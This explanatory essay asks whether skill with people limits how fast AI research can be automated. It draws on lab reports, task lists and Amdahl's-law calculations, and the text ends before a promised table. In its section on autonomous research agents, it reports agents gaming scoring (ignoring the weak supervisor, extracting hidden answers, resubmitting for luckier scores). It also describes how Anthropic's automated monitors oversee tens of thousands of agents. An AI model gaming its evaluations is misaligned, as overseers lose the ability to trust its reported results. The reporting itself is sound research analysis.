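# Whether automated AI research needs skill in dealing with people

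## The question and how to test it

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Leading laboratories already do this on a large scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code its staff merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

Much of the remaining work involves other people, such as hiring researchers, deciding who gets computing power, persuading investors, listening to users and winning approval for a release. If these activities limit how fast AI can progress, faster coding will change less than it might seem. If they rarely delay the next model, AI research could speed up a great deal even while AI systems remain poor at dealing with people. The answer matters for takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI capabilities rise once AI does most of the work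 of improving AI.

### The AI research loop

The AI research loop is the repeated cycle in which people and AI systems choose ideas, write code, run experiments, train a model, evaluate it, and use it to build the next one. Laboratories differ in how they divide the work, and the steps blur into one another, but a cycle goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers form hypotheses about what would improve a model and decide which of them deserve a share of the laboratory's computing power.
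2. Engineers write the code that an idea needs, collect or generate data for it, and fix bugs.
3. The team tries the idea on small models and extrapolates from the results, because large runs cost too much to repeat often.
4. Ideas that survive go into one large training run, which can take months.
5. Staff test what the new model can do and where it fails.
6. The same staff put the new model to work on its successor, often before the public can use it.

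*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) includes an anecdote about the last step. The report covers a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. An employee of a leading AI company told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks used to train a future model, which was far more than he could have made himself.

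Every step in the list happens on a computer. Toner and colleagues name several things a laboratory also needs that the list leaves out: raising money, hiring, buying or renting hardware, managing it, and managing office space. They set these "other functions" apart from the core of AI research, but that doesn't settle whether the functions can hold the core research back.

### What counts as human-facing skill

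Human-facing skill is the ability to get a result that depends on how another person responds. Examples include persuading an investor, managing a team, hiring a researcher, negotiating a contract and interviewing a user. Someone can do everything well and still fail because the other person refuses, resigns or gives a misleading answer. How long the work takes also depends on how quickly the other person responds.

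People often confuse social skill with research taste, the judgment about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Anthropic counts taste among the areas where humans still have the advantage. But a researcher can exercise taste alone, and the results of her experiments don't depend on whether anybody likes her. Anthropic's test of taste involved no persuasion. Its staff took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off on a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the human or the model had chosen better. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 won 64%. Anthropic had picked these moments because the human had erred. On 127 others, where the human's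 move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. So a gap in judgment remains, but it isn't evidence that AI research needs skill with people.

Other work is done by people today but does not inherently require them. When Claude began to produce more code than Anthropic's engineers could read, human code review became a bottleneck, a step that limits overall progress however fast the other steps improve. But the code needs only a check for errors, and an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change as well. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Similarly, an Anthropic employee said that colleagues used to ask one another for small favours, such as help in getting a script to run, and that each favour created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". They now ask Claude. Getting help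 from a colleague took some tact and the colleague's goodwill, but the research needed only a working script. The employee regretted losing these exchanges, but their loss did not slow the research.

Real jobs mix these skills. A research manager uses judgment to pick the next project and human-facing skill to talk a tired colleague out of leaving. A list of her tasks can miss the conversation with the colleague. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who co-wrote the CSET report, argues in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* (2025) that people apply important high-level skills throughout the working day, so these skills never appear on a to-do list. His argument is a reason to doubt quick conclusions drawn from job descriptions, including the one that supports the technical view of AI research.

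### Two positions on what sets the pace

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early statement of the technical view in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He calls the job of an AI researcher "fairly straightforward, in the grand scheme of things". The researcher reads the literature, comes up with ideas, implements experiments, interprets the results and repeats. All of this is virtual, he argues, so AI can take it over without robots or a biology laboratory. He also expects AI companies to spend less effort on dealing with people internally. A company can train and onboard one automated researcher and then make a hundred million copies, without worrying about office politics or "cultural acclimation".

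He accepts that some things would slow the process, and he considers computing power for experiments the most important limit. He also grants the economists' point that if AI automates 70% of a job, the remaining 30% soon becomes the bottleneck, and he expects a long tail of research skills that AI finds hard. In 2024 he guessed that this tail would cause a delay of a couple of years, with research going at least three times faster once AI could do over 90% of the work, and ten times faster or more by 2028 or 2029. Hardly any of the obstacles he discusses involve persuading outsiders. The argument's weak point is that he describes the researcher's job thoroughly but gives far less attention to the institution that employs the researcher.

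Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson similarly suggest in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that future AI systems may handle the entire development cycle alone, from research questions through experiments to refining new systems. Leaders of two laboratories have since claimed that the process has begun. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writing that "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening", and Sam Altman of OpenAI describing a "larval version" of it a year earlier.

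Others think that people and institutions limit the pace. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI models are becoming central to their own development, but he expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. One source of friction is supervision. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four AI agents, and some people can still benefit from thirty or forty, but hardly anyone could think up three or four hundred useful tasks a day. Another is politics, since research requires billions of dollars' worth of computing power and human leaders will continue to decide who gets it and which bets to make.

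A reader can accept nearly everything Lambert's essay says about slow progress and still doubt that skill in dealing with people is what AI research lacks. Lambert says the politics will never go away, but also that it "isn't a substantial friction". He argues mostly from technical complexity, since agents are good at improving a single number, whereas building a leading model means balancing many at once. Thinking up four hundred good tasks for agents also takes judgment rather than skill with people, because the agents don't need to be persuaded.

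Anthropic's position is somewhere between the two camps. It reports that its employees now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, and it considers the most likely future to be one in which humans keep setting directions while AI does the rest. In its scenario of full automation, however, the pace of AI development depends only on computing power. The slow human processes it lists, such as elections and the years a patient must take a drug before anyone knows its long-term effects, come after the research, so they delay the benefits of AI to society but would not delay the next model.

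The CSET workshop brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Toner and colleagues found that participants with strong views fell into two clusters. One expected rapid progress to extremely advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that levels off while AI still falls short of humans in some key areas. The report cites *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, as an example of the first view, and *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, as an example of the second. The second forecast depends on the research loop. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote on the AI as Normal Technology website, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI that improves itself.

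Participants kept misunderstanding one another because they pictured automation differently, and the CSET report describes four scenarios they had in mind. In the first, AI does a growing share of the research, each gain speeds up the next, and early bottlenecks do not last. The second starts the same way, but the research yields too little to keep the process going, and capabilities level off. In the third, AI automates some activities, the rest limit overall progress, and humans stay closely involved. In the fourth, progress may be very fast but keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution. The report's examples of activities that resist automation in the third scenario are inventing whole research programmes and operating data centres, neither of which is mainly about dealing with people.

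More data may not settle the disagreement over how fast AI will progress. If someone who expects slow progress points to AI's clumsiness with a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects fast progress can answer that better software tools will soon fix it. Toner and colleagues conclude that each side can use its assumptions to explain away contrary evidence. Single tasks are easier to argue about than whole forecasts, because one can ask how a month's delay in a given task would affect the next model.

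### Critical path, slack and Amdahl's law

In project planning, the critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Any delay on this chain delays the whole project. Other steps have slack, which is how long they can be delayed before they delay the project.

A hypothetical laboratory needs 75 days to produce each new model. AI then makes coding and evaluation ten times faster, but the other work takes as long as before.

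| Step | Days at first | Days with faster coding and evaluation | Days if the trial overlaps the next cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Training | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Evaluation | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| User trial | 15 | 15 | off the critical path |
| Whole cycle | 75 | 48 | 33 |

A tenfold improvement in two steps has made the whole cycle only about 1.6 times faster. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science which says that speeding up part of a process can never save more time than that part took. If the part took a fraction *p* of the original time and now goes *s* times faster, the whole process goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is 30 days out of 75, or 0.4, and *s* is 10. Even instant coding and evaluation would leave 45 days. The user trial takes as long as before, but its share of the cycle has grown from 20% to 31%. A related effect in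 economics is Baumol's cost disease, in which activities whose productivity grows slowly tend to take a rising share of cost as the others get cheaper.

The laboratory can shorten the cycle to 33 days without speeding up the trial if it starts the next model before the users have finished. This is easier than making AI better at running trials, but it works only if work on the next model can begin without the users' assessment. If the trial reveals a fault that the next model has to correct from the first day, the cycle is 15 days longer again.

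Slack can also run out. Suppose the same laboratory needs a new funding round every four cycles, and a round takes 90 days. At 33 days a cycle, four cycles last 132 days, so the round has 42 days of slack and doesn't delay research. If faster training cuts the cycle to 20 days, four cycles last only 80 days. The round still takes 90, so the money arrives 10 days late, and fundraising limits the laboratory to one model every 22.5 days on average. A human-facing task that causes no delay today may therefore cause one later, though a laboratory that foresees this could raise enough for eight cycles at once.

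Newman brought Amdahl's law into the debate over fast AI progress with *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a thread in the discussion that followed, divides AI research into 200 hypothetical activities. In the example, AI far surpasses humans at 150 of them, moderately surpasses them at 40, and gives little help with the last 10. If those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times faster. That limit still allows an enormous acceleration, so the share of work that AI barely speeds up matters as much as whether such work exists. Newman softened his position in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. He admitted misreading parts of the *AI 2027* model and still found its very high speed-ups hard to accept, but said his intuition might be wrong.

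One good objection to the sum with 200 activities is that an AI system that is only as good as a person at the last 10 may still do them much faster, since software can run at many times human speed. *Situational Awareness* predicts a factor of ten to a hundred. This objection holds for drafting a research plan but not for negotiating, because a negotiator who thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait for the other party to call back. Human-facing tasks are therefore more likely than most to be the slow ones that hold up research, provided that they lie on the critical path.

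### Four questions for each case

Whether a particular human-facing task limits the pace of AI research comes down to four questions.

1. Does the next model wait for this task? A task with slack may cost a great deal of money and effort without delaying anything.
2. Can the people already there do it fast enough? Laboratories employ managers, recruiters and fundraisers. Where they keep up, research can accelerate even if AI has no talent for their work.
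3. Can the laboratory drop the task or replace it? It might raise money less often, or ask a model for the help that a colleague used to give. Some approvals allow no such escape, because a law or a contract demands a particular person's consent.
4. Can AI do it? The evidence here is thin. Toner and colleagues note that existing tests of AI drastically underrepresent "messy" tasks, a class that includes those that require interaction with people. And a skilled AI system would save only the time that the laboratory's own side spends on the task. The investor, the recruit or the official on the other side would still need time to decide.

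## What the work consists of: two task lists and one laboratory's figures

Economists usually track automation by dividing a job into tasks and asking which ones a machine can do. In the United States they rely on O\*NET, a government database of the tasks and skills involved in about 1,000 occupations. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has made a more detailed list for AI research alone. Anthropic has since used Epoch AI's rating scale to estimate how much of its research its models carry out.

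### The government's fifteen tasks

O\*NET OnLine, the government database of occupations, has no entry for researchers at leading AI companies. The closest entry is *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, an occupation with about 40,300 employees in 2024. It lists 15 tasks without separating the technical ones from the human-facing ones. If we apply the definition of human-facing skill and ask whether each task's result depends on how another person responds, six tasks are technical, four are human-facing, and five could be either.

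| Group | Tasks, in shortened form |
|---|---|
| Technical (6) | Solve hardware and software problems; apply theory to create new technology; design computers and software; analyse problems with logic and mathematical models; judge whether project plans are feasible; maintain and secure networks |
| Human-facing (4) | Meet managers, vendors and others to win their cooperation; consult users, managers, vendors and technicians about computing needs; direct departments and coordinate their projects with other departments; take part in staffing decisions and direct the training of subordinates |
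| Could be either (5) | Assign or schedule tasks; take part in multidisciplinary projects; develop and interpret the organisation's goals and policies; develop performance standards and evaluate work; prepare, approve and adjust budgets |

Between 4 and 9 of the 15 tasks (27% to 60%) are therefore human-facing. The range is wide because several of the five doubtful tasks change depending on whether they involve a person or an AI agent. For example, a manager who gives an engineer a dull job has to consider whether the engineer will resent it, which isn't a concern with an AI agent. Similarly, employees may dispute their performance standards, whereas a model's standards are a set of tests. As agents take over more of the work, some of these tasks become technical even if AI gets no better at dealing with people.

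The entry also includes survey results that make the occupation look quite sociable. Of the people surveyed, 62% reported constant contact with others, 69% had face-to-face discussions every day, and 49% rated dealing with customers or the public as extremely important. The 21 skills in the entry include active listening, speaking and social perceptiveness, but not persuasion or negotiation.

These figures describe an occupation where colleagues are human. Some of the contact happens only because a project is too big for one person, so people have to divide the work and keep one another informed. Anthropic's staff used to ask one another for small favours, which a survey like this would have counted as contact, and research continued without those favours. The survey can't separate this kind of contact from contact that research would need however few people did it.

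Epoch AI considers the government's list too coarse for tracking AI research. Its first task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which describes almost everything an AI engineer does. An AI system that writes all the code but can't decide what to build does part of this task, but the list doesn't show which part. The tasks that involve dealing with people are just as broad. Taking part in staffing decisions and training subordinates could mean reading applications, talking a candidate out of accepting a rival's offer, or teaching a newcomer to use the company's computers. AI might be good at reading applications and teaching newcomers long before it can talk a candidate out of a rival's offer.

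### Epoch AI's list of more than sixty tasks

In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho propose a replacement. They divided the research workflow of a leading AI company into six categories and then into more than sixty tasks, drawing on earlier literature and their own brainstorming. Epoch AI published the essay in a newsletter for informal and opinionated pieces, which represent their authors' views and not necessarily the institute's.

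One of the six categories, "Run", shows how fine the division is. It has three parts:

- monitoring training and evaluation runs, which means catching problems as they emerge and getting the run back on course;
- operating the hardware, which means keeping large clusters of computers healthy, busy and quick to recover from faults;
- keeping the service stable for people who use the finished models.

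The authors then divided each part into individual tasks, splitting a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its pieces at very different times. They also divided more finely the tasks that call for research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular method of refining a trained model, because people disagree about how soon AI will acquire taste.

The list is meant to stop forecasters from extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. Many forecasts rely on the growth of computing power or on the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Epoch AI points out that the tests used to measure task length leave out much of what researchers do, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success. With a full list of tasks, a forecaster could see which parts of the job a rising test score covers.

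The essay does not discuss hiring, fundraising or interviewing users. Its examples are mostly technical, such as writing code for an experiment, watching a training run and deciding what to try next. This is partly because the authors set out to describe the research workflow, and other departments of a company usually handle recruitment and fundraising. Research could still depend on those departments, so the list supports the technical view of AI research less than it first seems to. The authors present the list as a first attempt and ask readers to point out missing tasks.

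They rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far they think current AI automates it. They call the ratings "quite subjective" and suggest that internal tests might eventually replace them. The table pairs each level with a hypothetical example from hiring.

| Level | What AI does | Hypothetical example: hiring a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The recruiter works without AI |
| 1 | Gives occasional help that doesn't change how people work | AI polishes the job advertisement |
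| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person drives the work and reviews everything | AI sorts the applications and drafts replies |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | AI finds candidates and holds first interviews, and the recruiter chooses among them |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | AI runs the search and negotiates terms, and a manager approves the offer |
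| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI finds, persuades and hires the researcher |

The scale describes only the laboratory's side of a task. A recruit still needs time to decide, so a laboratory could go from level 0 to level 5 without filling its posts much faster.

Epoch AI cautions that a human researcher may have to write a memo summarising the main results, but AI systems might not need memos if they have other ways of communicating with one another. The same could be true of other tasks that exist because researchers are human, such as settling a newcomer into a team or calming a quarrel over credit. A list of what people do today would count all of these as obstacles to automation, although an automated laboratory might drop most of them. Epoch AI also accepts in a footnote that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like present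 research, in which case the list would miss what mattered.

They also expect that new tasks may appear, some of which could involve people. A laboratory that runs thousands of agents has to convince someone that the agents are under control, perhaps a regulator or an insurer who wants to talk to a human being. A list of present tasks may therefore overstate some parts of an automated laboratory's human-facing work and understate others.

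### Anthropic's index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, proposes that laboratories publish three kinds of figures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. For the first, Anthropic built a prototype, the R&D Automation Index, which applies Epoch AI's scale to the company's own work.

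According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Work that Claude leads is at level 4, and none of the work had reached level 5. More than 90% had reached level 3 or higher by August, so more than 64% was at level 3, where a person still directs the AI closely, and less than 10% was at level 2 or below.

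Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in how closely a person has to direct the work. If many tasks were already near the boundary in February, a moderate improvement in the models, or in the staff's willingness to trust them, could have moved a lot of work to level 4 at once. The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Claude became 26 times as useful.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate its product. If the models' ratings are too high, the 26% is too high as well. The trend is more believable than the level, provided Anthropic rated February's work the same way as August's.

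Written records can also miss work that involves dealing with people. A bug fix leaves a complete written trail, but a telephone call to an investor or a conversation in which one team leader persuades another to give up some computing time may leave none. In the government's survey, 64% of computer research scientists spoke on the telephone every day and 69% had daily discussions in person. Unless Anthropic's staff are very different, an index based on written records will tend to give such work too little weight.

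The index covers management and hiring only if Anthropic counts them as AI research and development. In its June article, Anthropic divided the work of building a leading model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next). Managing staff, hiring them and raising money come under neither heading, so the index leaves them out if it uses the same division. If it does include some management, the 26% combines this with everything else. Either way, the rise since February is evidence that a large part of research and engineering can move to AI without waiting for Claude to become better at dealing with people. It does not show whether Claude has become better at this.

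### Why code review became a bottleneck

The June article also measures the rise in output behind the code-review bottleneck. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. But quantity was the problem for reviewers, who have to read useless lines as well as useful ones.

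Reviewers judge whether the code works and whether another engineer could build on it, which they can do alone. Reviewing a colleague's code also takes tact, since the reviewer may have to tell her that her design is poor, and she may argue back. The move to AI-written code raised the demand for human judgment but removed most of the need for tact, because a reviewer can reject Claude's code without worrying about anyone's feelings.

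A better automated reviewer would relieve the shortage, though the present one misses too many bugs to replace people. Anthropic has gone further in rationing human attention when it oversees its agents. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, usually within seconds, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000 that month. A second system looks at the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Staff see about 50 of these, or one in 2,000. Human review at that level does not hold up the agents' work, though it may or may not be enough for safety.

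Anthropic illustrates the judgment that AI still lacks by describing how its staff advance. A new employee fixes a button that someone else has reported as broken. A more experienced one finds out why a network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what the team should build in the next quarter. Claude can now take a goal and find its own method, which puts it at about the second stage, but Anthropic still sees large gaps in its ability to choose goals. A senior employee also has to win the team's support for her choice, which takes skill in dealing with people, though this skill matters less as agents make up more of the team.

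Anthropic's surplus of ideas is harder to classify. Picking the best ones takes judgment, but the people whose projects are rejected have to accept the decision and move to other work, and they may leave if the company handles this badly. Anthropic suggests that the ability to spot and fix bottlenecks may become the most important skill an organisation can have. Much of that is management, so this is the best evidence in the article for the view that people determine how fast the research goes. Yet a surplus of ideas also protects the research from delay, because the laboratory can run a third team's experiment while two others argue over whose should go next.

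### Output has grown faster than progress

Code volume and the index measure activity. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, tried to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews with employees. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On benchmarks, the models had advanced as far in one year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and its best guess was that much of it came from the use of AI in research.

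Individual output seems to have grown more than that. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then available inside the company, as without any AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

| What changed | Estimated increase | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
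| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times | 2024 |
| Output per person, by the staff's own estimate | 4 times | Working without AI |
| Rate of improvement on well-specified tasks | 2 times | A year earlier |

The comparisons have different starting points, so the gaps between the rows are only suggestive. One would expect such gaps if something other than the speed of individual work limits progress. That could be slow human decisions, but it could also be a shortage of experimental compute, or that much of the extra code and output contributes little to the next model. The figures give no reason to prefer any one of these explanations.

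METR's estimate also has limits. The acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade automatically, and most work with people is messier. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent figure look better than it is. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the result properly. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the missing details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions match his own, including that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

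If the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic's progress doubled in a year when people still managed the company, hired its staff and raised its money throughout. AI did not have to take over this human-facing work for that to happen, because the people already doing it kept up.

A doubling is still compatible both with human-facing tasks that never cause a delay and with human-facing tasks that are about to become the main delay. If the doubling came entirely from shorter research cycles, then by Amdahl's law the steps that did not speed up took at most half of the original cycle. If they took close to half, they now fill nearly all of the cycle, and further improvements in coding would gain almost nothing. Part of the doubling may instead have come from larger gains per cycle, in which case the slow steps could have taken an even larger share.

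### A share of tasks is not a share of waiting time

We can't tell from task lists which of these possibilities is true, because the lists count tasks, not delays. Suppose a laboratory's research consists of 60 tasks, and AI does 57 of them without help, while the other three all involve people. The laboratory has automated 95% of its tasks, but that figure doesn't show how much those three delay the research.

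| Remaining task | Hours of staff work | Days until it is complete | Days of delay to the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a researcher for a project that starts next year | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Write a memo for colleagues | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Get a partner's consent to start the training run | 1 | 20 | 20 |

Hiring takes by far the most work and time, but it doesn't delay the next model. The partner's consent causes all of the delay, though it takes only one of the 44 hours of staff work. If the partner had agreed in advance, there would have been no delay, and the laboratory would still have automated 95% of its tasks.

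Weighting tasks by hours would not solve the problem. A record of researchers' time would count the consent as a single hour, because they would do something else while waiting for the answer. It would also make hiring look like the main obstacle. A laboratory that used such a record to decide which skill in dealing with people AI should learn next would choose recruitment, which would not make its next model arrive any sooner.

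The important facts are the order of the tasks and how long each one takes from start to finish. Epoch AI's list gives inputs and outputs for each category, which could help show which steps have to wait for others. Durations are harder to find, and they vary enormously for tasks that involve dealing with people. The same request for consent might take an hour when the partner trusts the laboratory and three months when it doesn't.

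## Research projects that AI agents ran without dealing with people

Giving AI agents a whole research project to run alone is a more direct test than any task list. An agent is an AI model that works through many steps by itself, using tools to write and run code. If agents finish a project without talking to anyone, the project needed no skill in dealing with people once it had begun. A failure is harder to interpret, because the agents may have lacked that skill, research taste or reliability. Reliability here means following instructions, catching one's own mistakes and reporting results truthfully.

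### Can a weaker model supervise a stronger one?

Anthropic ran the best-known project of this kind, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* in April 2026. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. People may one day have to train models smarter than themselves, and researchers imitate that situation by having a small model teach a larger one.

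First, the small model judges a set of examples, such as which of two chat replies is better, and gets some of them wrong. The larger model then learns from these flawed judgments. Finally, the researchers test the larger model on examples whose right answers they know. The floor of the score is the small model's own performance. The ceiling is what the larger model achieves when it trains on correct answers. A method's score is the share of the gap that it closes:

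score = (result with the method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the small model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a method that gets 75% right scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison was uneven because the agents were free to invent new methods and had more time. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. But the agents proposed the ideas, designed the experiments and interpreted the results themselves.

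The agents also worked somewhat like colleagues. Each posted its findings to a forum that the others could read, and uploaded its code for them to build on. In a human team, this sort of exchange can take tact, because people care about credit and dislike hearing that their idea has failed, but the agents managed it through the forum.

People influenced the work in one way, by giving each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as examining the model's internal workings or changing how much weight each training example received. Writing these nine hints takes some knowledge of the field but no skill in dealing with people. Without the hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and finished at almost three times the human score instead of four. Agents given more detailed instructions, in the form of a fixed sequence of steps, did worse than agents that planned their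 own work.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the project, describes the work's limits. The company's staff chose the scoring and picked a problem that was "unusually well-suited to automation" because a single number measures success. When the staff applied the agents' best method to other tasks, it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code. Another top method worked on mathematics but made performance worse on code.

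The results did not clearly hold for production-scale models either. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it gained half a point, which could be due to chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they implemented the method badly, because they tried only one simple way of drawing out the model's preferences. The agents may instead have found a trick that suits small models. One trial can't show which explanation is right, but neither involves skill in dealing with people.

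The agents also cheated. On the mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the small model. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks, and they had to find and disqualify the results. Because the agents are unreliable in this way, a person, or perhaps another AI system, has to check their work.

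Anthropic suggests that the number of ideas might compensate for a lack of research taste, since agents could find by trial and error what a gifted researcher would have guessed. That is plausible for this project, where each training run took less than two hours. Taste matters most when compute for experiments is scarce, so trial and error is less likely to replace it when training runs take months and no laboratory can do hundreds of them.

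### Other projects with a measurable goal

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so Anthropic warns against expecting anything similar in real training. The trend across models is more informative because they all had the same task. The result is based on running time and the correctness checks, so the model doesn't need to persuade anyone.

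Anthropic's next-step test comes closer to measuring research taste. In cases where researchers had taken a wrong turn, Anthropic's newer models improved on the researchers' next step more often than its older models did. But each case tested a single decision within a project that a person had already chosen, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. A model could become very good at such decisions and still choose projects badly.

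*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the April approach to ten ways in which models misbehave, including lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief and obeying a disguised harmful request. For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and trained a small model with the method for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks (standard tests), and the agent then tried again.

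A method's score was the geometric mean, across the benchmarks, of the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. With two benchmarks, that is the square root of the two shares multiplied together, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on one and none on the other scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by working only on the easiest benchmark. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

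For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The humans couldn't improve their ideas after submitting them, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so is partly due to luck. Researchers at leading laboratories might also have had better ideas.

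In a better test of whether agents need human guidance, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the same 30 human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The results were about equally good. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, although varied starting points had helped a great deal in April. The later agents used a newer model and began with a survey of the literature, which may have supplied the variety that people had to provide before.

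The August study also tested the approach on a large model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent around 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on only about 2,400 examples, that early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten problems, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. The audit covered only those ten problems, so the result doesn't show that an agent could replace the rest of Anthropic's safety training, but it weakens the objection that methods devised by agents work only on small models.

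Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, fewer than one might expect after April. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. But all the projects so far had a clear measure of success. The main concern in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is that in research without such a measure, the agents' work could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

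### Agents on open-ended questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this less tidy kind of research, using questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing the numbers inside it. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model that analyses tables of data becomes less accurate because the data have changed.

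For each question, an agent built on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personality paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the team's collaborators. Of the 11 who answered a question about it beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

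The detector project went wrong soon afterwards. Within 14 hours, its agent considered six approaches and rejected them all, based on small tests with artificial changes to the data. It then decided to argue that no detector of the desired kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this step "a huge leap". An AI reviewer rejected the drafts ten rounds in a row, and the agent responded by adding qualifications. It finished with 59% of its budget for model use unspent.

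Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures. The last column of the table applies the distinction between taste, reliability and human-facing skill.

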